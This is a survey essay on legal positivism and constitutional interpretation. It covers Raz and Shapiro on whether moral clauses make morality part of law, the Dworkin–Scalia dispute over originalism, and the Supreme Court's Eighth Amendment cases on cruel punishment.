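Raz used this distinction in *Incorporation by law* (2004), published in Spanish as *La incorporación por el Derecho* (2007). He pointed out that courts enforce contracts, the articles of companies and the rules of universities without making them part of the law of the land. If a statute directed judges to interpret legislation consistently with the Pope's edicts or Kant's writings, those texts would have some legal effect, but nobody would call them domestic law. Raz thought that moral clauses, like the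 rules on foreign law, give legal effect to a standard without making it law.

He accepted that a legislature can incorporate an outside text, and thought that the United Kingdom's Human Rights Act, taken as a whole, made rights from the European Convention on Human Rights part of British law. He also conceded that the line between belonging to the law and merely having legal effect is vague and seldom matters in practice. He still wanted to draw it, partly because people identify with their country's law or feel alienated from it.

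The comparison with foreign law supports Raz's claim that the moral standard does not become law, but it gives less support to his claim that morality is never a test of validity. An inclusive positivist who treats morality as a filter can agree that cruelty is not a law, since she claims only that cruel statutes are invalid. French law also determines what the restaurant owes before any judge hears the case, so the example shows that a standard from outside a legal system can affect people's legal position without a ruling. Inclusive positivists say the same about cruelty. An exclusive positivist can reply that French law consists of enactments and rulings, so an expert can report its content without moral argument, whereas nobody can report what is cruel in that way. But this reply relies on the sources thesis, not on the comparison.

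### Why judges do not need a clause to bind them to morality

Raz thought it better to ask how morality makes room for law than to ask, as legal theorists usually do, what room the law leaves for morality. A university's ban on offensive speech binds its students but not their parents, because the university has no jurisdiction over the parents. Morality has no such limit, so someone who has betrayed a confidence cannot say that it does not apply to him. It applies to everyone who can understand it, including judges.

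Raz denied that there is an independent legal point of view from which judges have only the duties that the law gives them and no moral ones. Legislators cannot create a duty for other people just by announcing that they want them to have it. If a statute really binds people, some principle must give the legislators the right to bind them, and Raz thought that any principle allowing some people to interfere so deeply with the lives of others is a moral one. A historian can describe what a legal system requires without believing that anyone ought to comply, just as she can describe Catholic doctrine without believing it. But a person who thinks that the law gives judges genuine duties has already accepted that morality binds them.

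Raz generally assumed that the legal systems he discussed were legitimate. He did not claim that a tyrant's decrees create genuine duties.

### Protecting a moral reason from the legislature

Raz argued that telling judges to consider cruelty or dignity serves a purpose even if they must act morally anyway. In his view, ordinary laws change what morality requires of people, and a moral clause limits those changes.

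Raz thought that legitimate law usually serves morality by making moral demands specific, public and uniform, and by making possible things that people could not achieve alone, such as large companies or modern cities. But it also prevents judges from acting on many moral considerations. For example, a doctor should not operate on a patient without consent, but morality may not settle exactly what the doctor must tell the patient first. A statute can settle it, and a judge then has to apply the statute even if she would have required more.

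Congress can decide how many years a thief should serve, and judges may not reopen that question merely because they would have chosen a shorter term. A constitutional ban on cruel punishment stops Congress from excluding the moral reason against cruelty in the same way. Raz therefore described such clauses as protecting morality from ordinary legislation, not as bringing it into the law.

Raz identified two other uses of moral clauses. Where courts can review statutes, a clause also divides law-making power, because judges who decide what counts as cruel shape how a ban on cruelty applies. A clause can also postpone part of a decision. When Raz bought a flat, he first fixed his budget, then chose a neighbourhood, then compared the flats on sale there, without reconsidering the budget at each later step. A legislature can likewise decide that unfair terms in consumer contracts should have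 no force and leave courts to decide which terms are unfair.

This account gives a reason to doubt the incorporation thesis. A judge who finds no statute or precedent on a question has to decide it on moral grounds, but nobody would say that the legislature's silence turns morality into law. A clause that prevents Congress from excluding the moral reason against cruelty leaves judges bound by that reason just as they would have been if Congress had done nothing, so it is hard to see why the clause should turn it into law. The case for incorporation is stronger for French law, which does not bind an English judge until English law requires her to apply it.

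However, Raz's description of the clause as a limit on the power of Congress helps inclusive positivists. An act beyond a lawmaker's powers is often invalid, and if Congress has no power to authorise cruelty, whether it has exceeded its powers seems to depend on what is cruel. Raz can answer that the limit works as a priority rule, which determines what courts apply when a statute conflicts with the Constitution. A judge can refuse to apply a statute without holding that it was never part of the law, just as she refuses to apply English sales law to the winemaker. This makes his reading coherent, but it doesn't rule out a constitution that goes further and makes cruel statutes invalid.

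### Courts that say they find unconstitutionality

Courts usually write as though a cruel statute had been defective all along, but Endicott (2007), in *Adjudication and the Law*, doubts that judicial language is so definite. He notes that when judges say "We hold that the defendant is liable", they typically don't specify whether the defendant was already liable or they are imposing a new liability, and they may not have made up their minds. He adds that they usually don't need to, because they can do justice according to law without deciding.

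His evidence comes from private disputes. Constitutional courts are sometimes more explicit, as when a German judgment declares a provision void, but even that may reflect a convention about how to word judgments. Endicott proposes a better test, under which a court applies existing law to the extent that it acts on reasons that legal institutions had already committed the courts to act on.

This test does not clearly favour Raz. The Eighth Amendment has committed American courts to act against cruel punishments since 1791, so a judge who sets aside a punishment because it is cruel seems to be applying existing law. An exclusive positivist can answer that the amendment committed the courts to asking whether a punishment is cruel, not to any particular answer. This reply is convincing for a disputed punishment such as lethal injection, but if nobody could honestly defend a punishment as humane,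 it is harder to believe that its cruelty was an open question until a court considered it.

Endicott helps exclusive positivists more on what a gap in the law means for the person who goes to court. Dworkin had imagined a Mrs Sorenson, injured by a drug that eleven firms had carelessly supplied. She could not prove whose pills she had taken. Dworkin argued that on Hart's theory the law was against her, since no enactment or ruling entitled her to compensation without that proof. Endicott replied that the law may empower the court to make a new rule under which each firm pays according to its market share. Similarly, the first prisoner to challenge a punishment may have no settled right to escape it, but the law does not require that he lose.

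### Whom the clause binds besides judges

The Eighth Amendment forbids cruel punishments but does not mention courts or specify who must not inflict them. Legislators and prison officers therefore seem to have as much reason to obey it as judges do.

An exclusive positivist can say that the clause directs everyone who makes law under the Constitution. A member of Congress who votes on a new punishment then has a legal duty to ask whether it is cruel. If the bill passes, the legislators' answer stands until a court gives a different one. In the Netherlands, where the constitution forbids courts to review whether Acts of Parliament are constitutional, the legislators' answer to a constitutional question is usually final. The text still gives them a duty, but no court can enforce it.

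Britain's Human Rights Act works much as exclusive positivists say all moral clauses do. As Raz quotes it, the Act requires judges, as far as possible, to interpret legislation compatibly with Convention rights, such as freedom from degrading punishment, but leaves incompatible Acts of Parliament valid. An inclusive positivist may ask why Parliament needed to say that such Acts remain valid if moral standards can never affect validity. The exclusive positivist will answer that Parliament was making clear that it had given judges no power to set its statutes aside.

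It is harder to describe the position of a prison officer whom a statute orders to crop a prisoner's ears. He has no power to make law or set it aside. Raz would say that morality forbids the act, but a theory about judges' powers does not settle whether the law also forbids it while he waits for a ruling.

### Two judges who reach different answers

Suppose two trial judges in different states are deciding whether five years of solitary confinement is cruel, and no higher court has ruled on this. One judge says yes and the other says no. Each has the power to decide, so both judgments take effect, and the direction in the clause may seem to make no difference.

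The exclusive positivist can distinguish between having a power and using it properly. If Dworkin's sergeant chooses the wrong men for the patrol, they still have to go. A judge's ruling binds the parties in the same way, even if the judge is wrong about what is cruel.

If a judge who answers a moral question wrongly has breached a legal duty, finding out what that duty was requires moral reasoning, which the sources thesis excludes. A strict exclusive positivist should therefore say that the law requires her only to make a conscientious moral judgment within the limits of the text and precedent. Whether she did so is a question of fact. Her duty to get the answer right is then a moral one, which she has regardless of the law.

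This position is consistent, but it implies that a judge who upheld ear-cropping after honest reflection would have violated no legal duty if no precedent stood in her way. Most lawyers would say that she had made a legal mistake. An appeal court could still use its own directed power to reverse her. The exclusive positivist would have to interpret talk of legal mistakes as meaning that she judged badly and that a higher court should replace her ruling.

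### Law as a limited part of morality

In *Law's limited domain confronts morality's universal empire*, the American legal theorists Alexander and Frederick Schauer give a different reason to doubt that law can absorb morality. They take morality to cover all the reasons that bear on what someone ought to do, and law to contain only some of them. Lawyers look for law in statutes and law reports, and consult Plato or a newspaper editorial only if those legal sources seem to authorise it. They also have to ignore some possibly good reasons, such as what the judge's mother would like the judge to decide. A law that incorporated all of morality would be a smaller set containing a larger one, which the two theorists compare to a mouse trying to swallow a python.

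Like Raz, Alexander and Schauer think that people need law because they disagree about what is right. All-knowing beings would not need it, so any law they had would either repeat morality or be immoral. If every moral consideration counted as a legal one, people would go on arguing about what to do and call it arguing about the law. Alexander and Schauer conclude that law must resist at least some moral claims, including some correct ones.

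This argument is about what law needs in order to function. The authors say they do not want to address the dispute about incorporation directly, and they describe the need for a limited domain as practical rather than strictly logical. An inclusive positivist can accept most of the argument, because a ban on cruelty brings only one part of morality into law.

Understanding morality this broadly makes the answer less secure than it looks. If a punishment is cruel only when nothing justifies the suffering it causes, a judge may have to consider deterrence, desert and public safety, which are most of the reasons that bear on punishment. A judge can avoid this by treating some kinds of suffering as cruel whatever their benefits, but she needs a reason to interpret the clause that way. Raz can accept that one clause lets a court consider a wide range of moral reasons, because on his account those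 reasons remain outside the law and only the ruling becomes part of it.

### How the law on cruelty grows

If the exclusive reading is correct, American law on cruel punishment consists of the Eighth Amendment and the court decisions under it, and it changes on the dates of those decisions. In 1962 the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for being addicted to drugs. In 1989 it allowed states to execute people with intellectual disabilities and people who had killed at sixteen or seventeen. It reversed itself on intellectual disability in 2002 and on age in 2005. On this reading, the 2002 and 2005 rulings changed the law rather than merely correcting mistakes about it.

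The Supreme Court's rulings leave gaps. For example, the Court has never decided whether keeping a prisoner in solitary confinement for years is cruel in itself. On the exclusive reading, a lawyer asking whether the Constitution forbids this can list the decisions on related punishments, but any argument beyond them is an argument for new law.

Lower courts should also follow an existing decision until a higher court changes it, however cruel the punishment is, but they do not always do so. In 2003 the Supreme Court of Missouri set aside the death sentence of Christopher Simmons, who had committed murder at seventeen, although the 1989 decision still stood. The Missouri judges were not simply following their own view of cruelty, because they relied mainly on evidence of a social fact, that the country had turned against such executions. But they treated the amendment as requiring something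 that no binding decision had yet recognised. An exclusive positivist can say that they exceeded their power, and that the US Supreme Court made their conclusion law when it upheld their judgment five to four in 2005.

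## Whether moral tests of validity can guide conduct, 1994–2005

The American legal philosopher Scott Shapiro thought two claims in Hart's 1994 postscript were incompatible. The first is soft positivism, which allows moral tests of validity. The second is that law as such has no purpose more specific than providing guides to conduct and standards for criticising it. In *On Hart's Way Out*, Shapiro (1998) argued that a rule whose validity depends on its moral merit cannot guide the judges who apply it.

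Shapiro relied on the practical difference thesis, which holds that a legal rule must be able, at least in principle, to change what people do or how they decide what to do. In *Rescuing Inclusive Legal Positivism from the Charge of Inconsistency*, Phillips (2011) describes three claims that Shapiro thinks cannot all be true: officials can adopt moral tests of validity, every legal system rests on a convention that gives courts a duty to apply certain rules, and every legal rule can make a practical difference. Shapiro recommends giving up the first.

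### Two ways a rule can guide

If a visitor reads in the traffic code that drivers must stop for pedestrians at a crossing, the rule guides him epistemically, because he learns from it what he has to do. The rule guides a local driver motivationally if she has known it for years and stops, although she is in a hurry, because the law requires it. A driver who stops only for fear of a fine has learned his duty from the rule, but the rule itself does not motivate him.

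Coleman's *Incorporationism, Conventionality, and the Practical Difference Thesis* (1998) connects epistemic guidance with Hart's "puzzled man", who needs no extra motive to obey the law and only wants to know what it requires.

Shapiro thinks that legal rules must be able to inform citizens, directly or indirectly, but need not motivate them, since a legal system can work whatever their reasons for obeying. For judges, a rule must be able to do at least one of the two. He takes his account of motivational guidance from Hart. A rule motivates a judge if she treats it as a reason to do what it requires, whatever that is, and as a reason to stop deliberating about whether to comply. Hart called such reasons content-independent and peremptory. He thought a judge need not believe the rule is morally right, since she might accept the law out of self-interest.

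Shapiro (2000), in *Law, morality, and the guidance of conduct*, proposed a thought experiment to test whether a rule can make a difference. If someone who consulted a rule and did what it required might have acted differently without consulting it, the rule can make a difference to her. Phillips gives the example of a law that requires people to recycle aluminium cans, which makes no difference to someone who already recycles every can but can make a difference to her neighbours. A rule fails the test only if it could not make a difference to anyone.

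### A principle that is law because it is fair

Suppose a country's rule of recognition directs judges to apply statutes and precedents and, where these don't settle a case, whatever principles are morally sound. A tug captain finds a fishing boat sinking and won't throw a rope until the owner promises him half his catch for the next ten years. The owner promises, survives and refuses to pay. No statute or precedent covers such bargains. The more ambitious version of inclusive positivism treats moral merit as a sufficient condition of validity. On that view, the country's law may already contain a principle against exploiting someone in mortal danger, simply because that principle is sound.

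A judge who accepts the rule of recognition decides that the bargain was unfair and rejects the captain's claim. Suppose she had never thought of the principle as a separate legal rule. Her commitment to the rule of recognition would still require her to do what is morally sound, so she would still reject the claim. The principle therefore adds nothing to that commitment, and Shapiro concludes that it cannot motivate her or any other judge who follows the rule of recognition.

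The judge cannot learn her duty from the principle either. She has to find out that it is sound before she can find out that it is law, and by then she already knows how to decide. Shapiro regards this as trivially true but is not sure that it should worry Hart, so he relies mainly on the claim that the principle cannot motivate her.

Suppose that Parliament has limited the reward for a rescue to a tenth of the boat's value. A judge who is committed to applying Acts of Parliament would not have arrived at a tenth without this Act, because Parliament could have chosen a fifth or set no limit. Shapiro thinks this difference is crucial. Legislatures can change what they require, whereas he takes the requirements of morality to be fixed, so a judge who is committed to following morality is already committed to all of them. He qualifies this in a note, saying that new kinds of behaviour may bring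 new moral rules, as computers did for copying software, but that old kinds remain subject to the same rules.

On Shapiro's argument, the moral part of the rule of recognition can still affect how judges decide cases. A judge who must apply sound principles when no precedent settles a case will decide some cases differently from one who must dismiss every unprecedented claim. Only the principles that the first judge derives from this instruction make no further difference. An inclusive positivist could accept this and say that the rule of recognition guides judges, while the principles only state what it requires. But her view would then be hard to distinguish from the exclusive positivist's claim that the law directs judges to reason morally.

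### A statute that is valid unless it is grossly unjust

The argument is much harder to apply to the more cautious version of inclusive positivism, which treats morality as a filter. In *Throwing Light on the Role of Moral Principles in the Law*, Kramer (2002) reserves the name "inclusive legal positivism" for this version. He describes the filter as a threshold test that officials may apply to all of a country's legal norms or only to some.

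Suppose a constitution declares that grossly unjust statutes are invalid, and Parliament requires householders to clear snow from the pavement by eight in the morning or pay a small fine. An official fines a man who clears his pavement at nine. The judge decides that the statute is not grossly unjust and upholds the fine. Without the statute, she would have had no reason to uphold the fine. Fairness may require people to clear their pavements, but it does not set the deadline or the amount of the fine. Parliament made the statute law, and the moral filter merely failed to exclude it. The statute therefore passes Shapiro's test, as the limit on rescue rewards does.

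Shapiro notes that his objection affects only the moral parts of a rule of recognition, which may also contain tests of how a rule was made. He uses the idea of a peremptory reason to extend the objection to moral filters. A judge who applies a moral filter makes her compliance with a statute conditional on "her judgment about the moral appropriateness of following the rule". He argues that because she is still deliberating about whether to comply, she does not treat the statute as a peremptory reason, so it does not motivate her in Hart's sense.

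But the judge in the snow case deliberates about only one question, whether the statute is grossly unjust. Once she has answered it, she does not ask whether nine o'clock would have been a better deadline or whether the fine is slightly too high. The statute excludes almost everything else she might have considered.

Kramer's *How Moral Principles Can Enter into the Law* (2000), which replies mainly to Shapiro's first article, defends inclusive positivism against this kind of objection. Kramer denies that a peremptory reason must exclude deliberation in all circumstances. Phillips illustrates Kramer's point with the Cookie Monster, who has been ordered to stop eating cookies but is on a desert island with only a jar of them. He may reconsider the order there, although it normally stops him from deliberating. Phillips sees no clear winner between Kramer and Shapiro. But if a reason must exclude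 all deliberation to guide, very few reasons guide anyone. Shapiro could instead require only that judges never reconsider a rule's merits, but then he would need to explain why a rule that excludes nearly all of that deliberation does not guide them.

### Whether every law must make a difference

Phillips reports that most inclusive positivists, among them Coleman, Waluchow, Kramer and Himma, answer Shapiro by denying that every legal rule must be able to make a practical difference. They think it is enough if some rules can. Himma (2000), in *H.L.A. Hart and the Practical Difference Thesis*, considers how much of the thesis belongs to Hart's theory. Hart's remark about the purpose of law concerns law as a whole, and a legal system can guide conduct even if a few of its rules guide nobody.

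Shapiro replies that guidance is a function of each legal rule, and that a rule can have this function only if there is some action it is supposed to bring about. A rule that fails to guide can still have the function, just as a damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood because it would pump blood if it worked. On Shapiro's view, the principle against exploiting people in danger cannot have this function, because no judge who follows the rule of recognition could ever need it.

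Duplicate laws are a harder case for Shapiro. If two statutes impose the same ban on fishing in a harbour, a judge who overlooks one will reach the same result by applying the other, yet few lawyers would say that one of them is therefore not law. Shapiro can answer that the duplication is accidental, because Parliament might have passed only one of the statutes, and a judge would then have needed it. In his view, moral principles could not have been absent in this way, so a principle that is law because it is sound is necessarily redundant. This explains why his test treats the two cases differently, but it does not show that a necessarily redundant rule cannot be law.

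Hart may not have thought that law has the function Shapiro attributes to it. He wrote that it is vain to seek a purpose for law beyond guiding and criticising conduct. He may have meant that guidance is law's purpose, or that people use law for so many purposes that theorists should not expect to find one.

Shapiro recognises that Dworkin can reject the practical difference thesis. On Dworkin's theory, a legal rule exists if it helps to justify a community's past political decisions, whether or not it could lead anyone to act differently. People do not generally think that the moral rule against murder exists to stop people from murdering, and Dworkin can say something similar about legal rules. Shapiro therefore directs his argument at positivists who think that law exists to guide conduct, a group in which he includes Hart.

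### What a general moral test leaves open

Waluchow replied that a rule can settle what a general moral test leaves open, and so give people at least partial guidance. Someone who knows only that the law must not be grossly unjust does not know when he must clear the snow, but he can find out from the statute.

This reply is convincing when a legislature or court has made the more specific rule. In the tug captain's case, nobody has. If the judge moves from "apply sound principles" to "do not enforce bargains that exploit mortal danger", she has made the standard more specific by her own moral reasoning. If she publishes that conclusion in a judgment, later judges can learn from it, but exclusive positivists will say that those judges are learning from a precedent.

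Judges can also make moral mistakes. Suppose a judge sincerely tries to apply sound principles but wrongly concludes that the captain's bargain set a fair price for a dangerous rescue. She accepts the rule of recognition but does not do what the principle requires. She might have decided correctly if she had known the principle as a settled legal rule, so the principle seems able to make a difference after all.

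Shapiro can reply that a judge who gets the morality wrong is not guided by the rule of recognition, just as someone who misreads a map is not following it. On that understanding, a judge guided by a rule of recognition that refers to morality will, by definition, do what morality requires. But the argument then applies only to judges who always reason correctly about morality, and actual judges might still benefit from treating moral principles as separate legal rules.

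Phillips adds that deliberating about a principle at one time does not prevent a judge from treating it as peremptory later. A judge may decide in March that it is wrong to enforce bargains made in mortal danger, accept that principle as settled, and apply it in June without reconsidering it. If she had not settled the question in March, she might have reasoned less carefully in June, perhaps out of sympathy for a particular captain. Shapiro can reply that the judge's own earlier conclusion guides her, and would do so even if the principle were not law.

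Phillips also relies on Hart's view that someone who gives a command intends the hearer to take the expression of that intention as a reason to act. Judge Earl, who decided the New York case of the murdering grandson, could have intended people to follow his maxim without deliberating about its merits, although its content is moral. This is true, but it gives an inclusive positivist little help, because people who followed the maxim for that reason would be relying on Earl's ruling, which is a social source.

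### Directed powers under the same test

Exclusive positivists say that a moral clause gives judges a directed power to set statutes aside. Kuiper (2012), in *Understanding Fundamental Secondary Rules and the Inclusive/Exclusive Legal Positivism Debate*, argues that this account has the same difficulty with guidance as the moral filter. She focuses on rules of adjudication and change, which give officials the power to decide disputes and alter the law, and thinks the debate has neglected them.

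According to an exclusive positivist, the snow statute is law because Parliament enacted it, but the judge still has to ask whether it is grossly unjust before she applies it. Her compliance therefore depends on a judgment about its merits, as it does on the inclusive account. If that dependence prevents a statute from guiding her, it does so on both accounts. No statute could then motivate judges under such a constitution, and Shapiro's argument would count against the exclusive positivist's claim that these statutes are law.

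An exclusive positivist can answer that citizens and judges can still learn from the statute what Parliament requires, without moral reasoning. But an inclusive positivist can say that this is equally true under inclusive positivism. The text does not show whether the statute is grossly unjust, and judges must work this out under exclusive positivism too.

The idea of directed powers works better in the tug captain's case. An exclusive positivist does not claim that an unenacted principle was already law, so he does not have to explain how it could guide anyone before the judge ruled. Shapiro's argument therefore gives some reason to prefer exclusive positivism's account of unenacted principles, but little reason to prefer its account of constitutional limits on statutes.

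Kuiper concludes that inclusive and exclusive positivists can describe the same legal systems by giving different functions to their basic rules, and that further arguments of this type will probably be fruitless.

### Guidance without legitimacy

Shapiro acknowledged that his argument had much in common with Raz's argument from authority. He explained that Raz sees rules as standing between people and the reasons that apply to them, whereas Shapiro sees them as standing between competing standards of conduct. In a survey published in 2001, Waluchow named authority and guidance as the two questions on which the recent debate had focused.

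A more important difference is that Shapiro's argument does not require law to claim moral authority. He began his 1998 article by observing that nobody denies law claims legal authority, but that whether it also claims moral authority is a separate question. Even officials who disclaimed any right to rule would need people to act on their decrees. Objections to Raz's account of legitimate authority, such as that better judgment does not give anyone a right to command, therefore do not affect Shapiro's argument.

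Shapiro's argument does not depend on moral disagreement either. Coleman had once taken Raz to mean that law must be identifiable without controversy, but he withdrew that reading in 1998. Shapiro's objection to the principle in the tug captain's case would apply even if everyone agreed that the bargain was unfair. Judges would then be even less likely to need a separate legal principle against it.

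Unlike Raz, Shapiro must claim that a rule is law only if it can make a practical difference. Someone who doubts that law claims moral authority may find this easier to accept than Raz's premise, especially since Hart himself stressed guidance. It is harder to accept as a condition that every rule must meet.

### How far the argument touches citizens

Shapiro's conclusion about motivation concerns only people who already follow a rule of recognition that refers to morality, and ordinary citizens need not know of such a rule. A fisherman who has never heard of the rule of recognition is not already committed to applying sound principles. If he reads in a newspaper that bargains made in mortal danger are not binding, he may refuse to pay a captain whom he would otherwise have paid. The principle then seems to have made a difference to what he does.

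Shapiro can ask how the newspaper found out. If its legal correspondent relied on a judgment, the fisherman has learned about a precedent. If she worked out for herself that such bargains are unfair, he is relying on her moral opinion, and he would have had the same information if she had presented it as ethics rather than law. He cannot find the principle in a public record, as he could find an Act of Parliament.

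A statute under a moral filter raises no such difficulty for most citizens. A householder who reads that he has to clear the snow by eight can do so without asking whether the law is grossly unjust. The filter affects him only if he has some reason to think that the statute fails it. He can then still learn from the text what Parliament wants, but not whether he has a legal duty to comply.

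## Originalist and moral readings of abstract guarantees, 1996–2026

American lawyers argued about whether judges should reason morally at all, while philosophers debated whether a moral test of validity could guide judges. Originalists think a constitutional provision keeps the meaning it had when Americans adopted it, so judges should consult history. Dworkin thought judges have to work out for themselves what equality or freedom from cruelty requires.

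### The moral reading and its limits

In *Freedom's Law*, Dworkin (1996) proposed a "moral reading" of the Constitution, in which everyone interprets its abstract language by reference to moral principles about political decency and justice. This extends his 1972 argument that the ban on cruel punishments appeals to the concept of cruelty, not to the framers' conception of it. According to *Earl Warren Is Dead*, The New Republic's review of the book, Dworkin wanted judges to take these principles at the most general level and urged elected officials to attempt the moral reading too, but gave judges the last word.

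Dworkin accepted that text and history limit the moral reading. Many provisions, such as the requirement that the president be at least 35 years old, contain no moral principle for judges to interpret. History helps to establish what the framers of a provision meant to say, but Dworkin distinguished this from the consequences they expected it to have. The Congress that proposed the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection tolerated segregated schools in Washington, but he thought the guarantee condemned segregation.

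He also required integrity, under which a judge may not read a moral principle into a clause, however attractive she finds it, unless it fits the structure of the Constitution and the main lines of earlier decisions. For example, a judge who believes that justice requires equal wealth cannot read that requirement into the equal protection clause, because nothing in American practice fits it. Dworkin (2015), in *The Arduous Virtue of Fidelity*, an essay first published in 1997, added that integrity might occasionally require a result that contradicts the best interpretation of the text apart from the history of its enforcement.

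These limits exclude eccentric results but leave many disputed cases open. The Constitution mentions capital crimes, and the Supreme Court has upheld the death penalty in principle since 1976. A judge who thinks executions cruel would have to show that decisions striking down other punishments rest on a principle that also rules out executions. Two judges who respect the same limits could easily disagree about whether she had succeeded.

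### Scalia's originalism

Antonin Scalia, who sat on the Supreme Court from 1986 to 2016, set out his originalism in lectures at Princeton, published in 1997 as *A Matter of Interpretation* with replies by Dworkin and others. He did not want judges to search for the framers' intentions. He read Alexander Hamilton and James Madison to learn how informed people understood the text at the time, and gave equal weight to John Jay and Thomas Jefferson, who had not helped to draft it.

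Scalia thought the whole purpose of a constitution is to prevent change. In his view, people who adopt a bill of rights doubt that moral standards always improve, and want to protect certain rights from later generations. His example was a 1990 case in which the Supreme Court allowed a child to testify about sexual abuse over closed-circuit television. The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, and Scalia thought the majority had removed a liberty because society had become more concerned about children's distress.

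Antonin Scalia argued that people who want the Constitution to evolve cannot agree on what should guide its evolution, which might be opinion polls or the philosophy of John Rawls or Aristotle. He predicted that once voters realise that judges decide what the Constitution ought to mean, they will choose judges who share their moral views, and the majority will then control the rights that were supposed to restrain it.

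Scalia admitted that originalists sometimes disagree about what a text meant or how it applies to new things such as sound trucks, but he thought they at least know they are looking for its original meaning.

### What Scalia and Dworkin said about "cruel"

Dworkin replied that fidelity to the original meaning supports the moral reading. He distinguished semantic originalism, which gives a text the meaning its drafters intended, from expectation originalism, which gives it the consequences they expected. In his view, Scalia professed the semantic kind but relied on expectations when defending the death penalty. According to The New Republic's review of *A Matter of Interpretation*, Dworkin conceded a great deal by claiming to be the true originalist.

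Scalia accepted that the Eighth Amendment contains an abstract principle, but thought it refers to what Americans considered cruel in 1791. He denied that it covers only the punishments its framers had in mind. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin vs. Scalia Notes for March 3*, he thought it rules out torture with cattle prods, bright lights and recorded music, although nobody in the eighteenth century knew of these methods. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) calls Scalia's reading abstract and dated. Dworkin had assumed that an abstract principle could not also be dated, and had pictured Scalia as defending a concrete list of banned punishments.

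The framers could have written a dated principle, but Dworkin thought they did not because, like the father who forbids unfairness, they used an ordinary moral word and gave no date. Scalia thought they did, because a ban on whatever a later generation considers cruel would offer no protection if that generation became more brutal. This objection applies to a test of changing public opinion, which Dworkin did not defend. A ban on what is in fact cruel would bind a brutal generation too. Scalia's stronger point is that the judges of a brutal generation would probably share its errors, while the historical record would not change.

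Scalia and Dworkin also disagreed about the Fifth Amendment, which requires a grand jury for capital crimes and forbids the state to take life without due process. Scalia inferred that the Constitution permits the death penalty. Dworkin replied that these provisions regulate executions if the state carries them out, but do not guarantee that the state will always be allowed to do so.

Flogging is a harder case for Scalia. The Congress that proposed the Eighth Amendment also passed a 1790 statute punishing theft with up to 39 lashes. In a lecture published in 1989, Scalia said he could not imagine upholding a flogging statute and might prove a faint-hearted originalist. In a 2013 interview he repudiated that description and said a flogging law would be stupid but constitutional.

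### Original meaning and expected applications

Later writers developed the distinction between what a provision means and how its adopters expected it to apply. Suppose a 1900 statute banned dangerous building materials, and its drafters thought asbestos was safe. Asbestos was dangerous, so the statute covered it from the start, and a court applying the ban to asbestos does not change the meaning of "dangerous".

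Mark Greenberg and Harry Litman argued in *The Meaning of Original Meaning* (1998) that an originalist must allow that a practice can be unconstitutional even if everyone accepted it when the provision was adopted. Scalia treated such practices as nearly conclusive about a provision's meaning, but Greenberg and Litman thought they were only evidence of it, since people can misapply their own principles.

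Jack Balkin took the distinction further in *Living Originalism* (2011). He thought that fidelity to the Constitution requires following the original meaning of its words and its underlying principles, and that each generation has to decide how to apply them. On his view, the Eighth Amendment bans punishments that are cruel and unusual as people today apply those concepts, even if people in 1791 would have applied them differently. Balkin called himself an originalist, though he reached many of the results that Scalia's opponents wanted.

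Scalia's defenders can answer that asbestos is a misleading comparison. The legislators who passed the statute were wrong about lung disease, and scientists could correct them without changing anyone's values. If Americans in 1791 thought that hanging was painless and doctors later proved otherwise, an originalist could correct that mistake too. But most disagreement about the death penalty is moral, and a judge who overrules the people of 1791 on a moral question has no comparable proof. Whether this matters depends on whether some moral judgments are true regardless of what anyone believes, a question Hart declined to answer.

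### Originalism as the law of the land

Scalia defended originalism mainly as the best way to protect rights and restrain judges. William Baude and Stephen Sachs defend it with a positivist argument. They think originalism is correct because it is the law in the United States, and that it is the law because of what American officials do and accept.

Baude argued in *Is Originalism Our Law?* (2015) that judges treat the original meaning as the ultimate test, and follow precedents and long practice only because the original law allows them to. He thought the Supreme Court does not openly choose something else over the original meaning when the two explicitly conflict. Sachs argued in *Originalism as a Theory of Legal Change* (2015) that American law consists of the founders' law and all lawful changes since. Lawyers still trace their powers to the founding and do not claim that a later revolution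 replaced its law.

The Eighth Amendment cases are awkward for the argument that judges accept originalism, because the Supreme Court has said that the standards of 1791 do not decide whether a punishment is excessive. A defender can reply that the original meaning allows for changing standards, so those cases do not reject it. But then nearly any decision is compatible with originalism, which weakens the evidence that judges accept it. Sachs can also say that judges share a commitment to the founders' law but misapply it. Positivists have answered Dworkin's objection from disagreement in the same way. But in both cases, if officials disagree deeply enough about what counts as law, there may be no shared rule for them to misapply.

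### Counting states and judging cruelty

The test that Scalia attacked comes from *Trop v. Dulles* (1958). Albert Trop, an American private in Morocco, escaped from a military prison in 1944 and gave himself up the next day. A court martial convicted him of desertion, and the government later refused him a passport because he had lost his citizenship for deserting in wartime. Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for four justices, considered this punishment cruel and unusual. He wrote that the Eighth Amendment must draw its meaning from "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society". He cited a survey of 84 countries, only two of which took away citizenship for desertion, and argued that making a man stateless destroys his whole standing in organised society.

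Warren's phrase "evolving standards of decency" leaves open whether judges should find out what society thinks or decide for themselves what is decent. Later courts did both. They counted the states that forbade a punishment, looked at how often juries imposed it, and then asked whether it served any legitimate purpose. JURIST's *Hamm v. Smith* (2025) describes these as objective and subjective tests.

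Scalia tried to eliminate the subjective test in *Stanford v. Kentucky* (1989), which allowed states to execute people for murders they committed at sixteen or seventeen. He found that state laws showed no consensus against the practice. He denied that judges should add their own view of whether the punishment was acceptable, but only three justices joined that part of his opinion. Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote he needed for the result, thought the court had a duty to make its own judgment.

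In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. Eighteen of the 38 states with the death penalty exempted them, and the majority agreed with those states because it doubted that such executions would deter murder or serve retribution. Scalia objected in dissent that eighteen was less than half of the 38.

*Roper v. Simmons* (2005) also counted states, but overruled *Stanford*. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who had joined Scalia's whole opinion in 1989, now wrote for the majority. To the states that had the death penalty but exempted offenders under eighteen, he added the twelve with no death penalty, for a total of thirty. Scalia replied that this was like including the Amish in a survey about electric cars. Kennedy then gave the court's independent judgment that people under eighteen are less mature, more open to pressure and still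 forming their characters, so they do not deserve the worst punishment. O'Connor accepted that judges must make a moral judgment, but dissented because she was not convinced that every seventeen-year-old murderer is less to blame than every adult.

| Case | Punishment | State laws at the time | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stanford* (1989) | Death for murder at 16 or 17 | Of 37 states with the death penalty, 15 excluded 16-year-olds and 12 excluded 17-year-olds | Allowed |
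| *Atkins* (2002) | Death for people with intellectual disabilities | 18 of 38 states with the death penalty excluded them | Banned |
| *Roper* (2005) | Death for murder under 18 | 18 of 38 excluded them | Banned |
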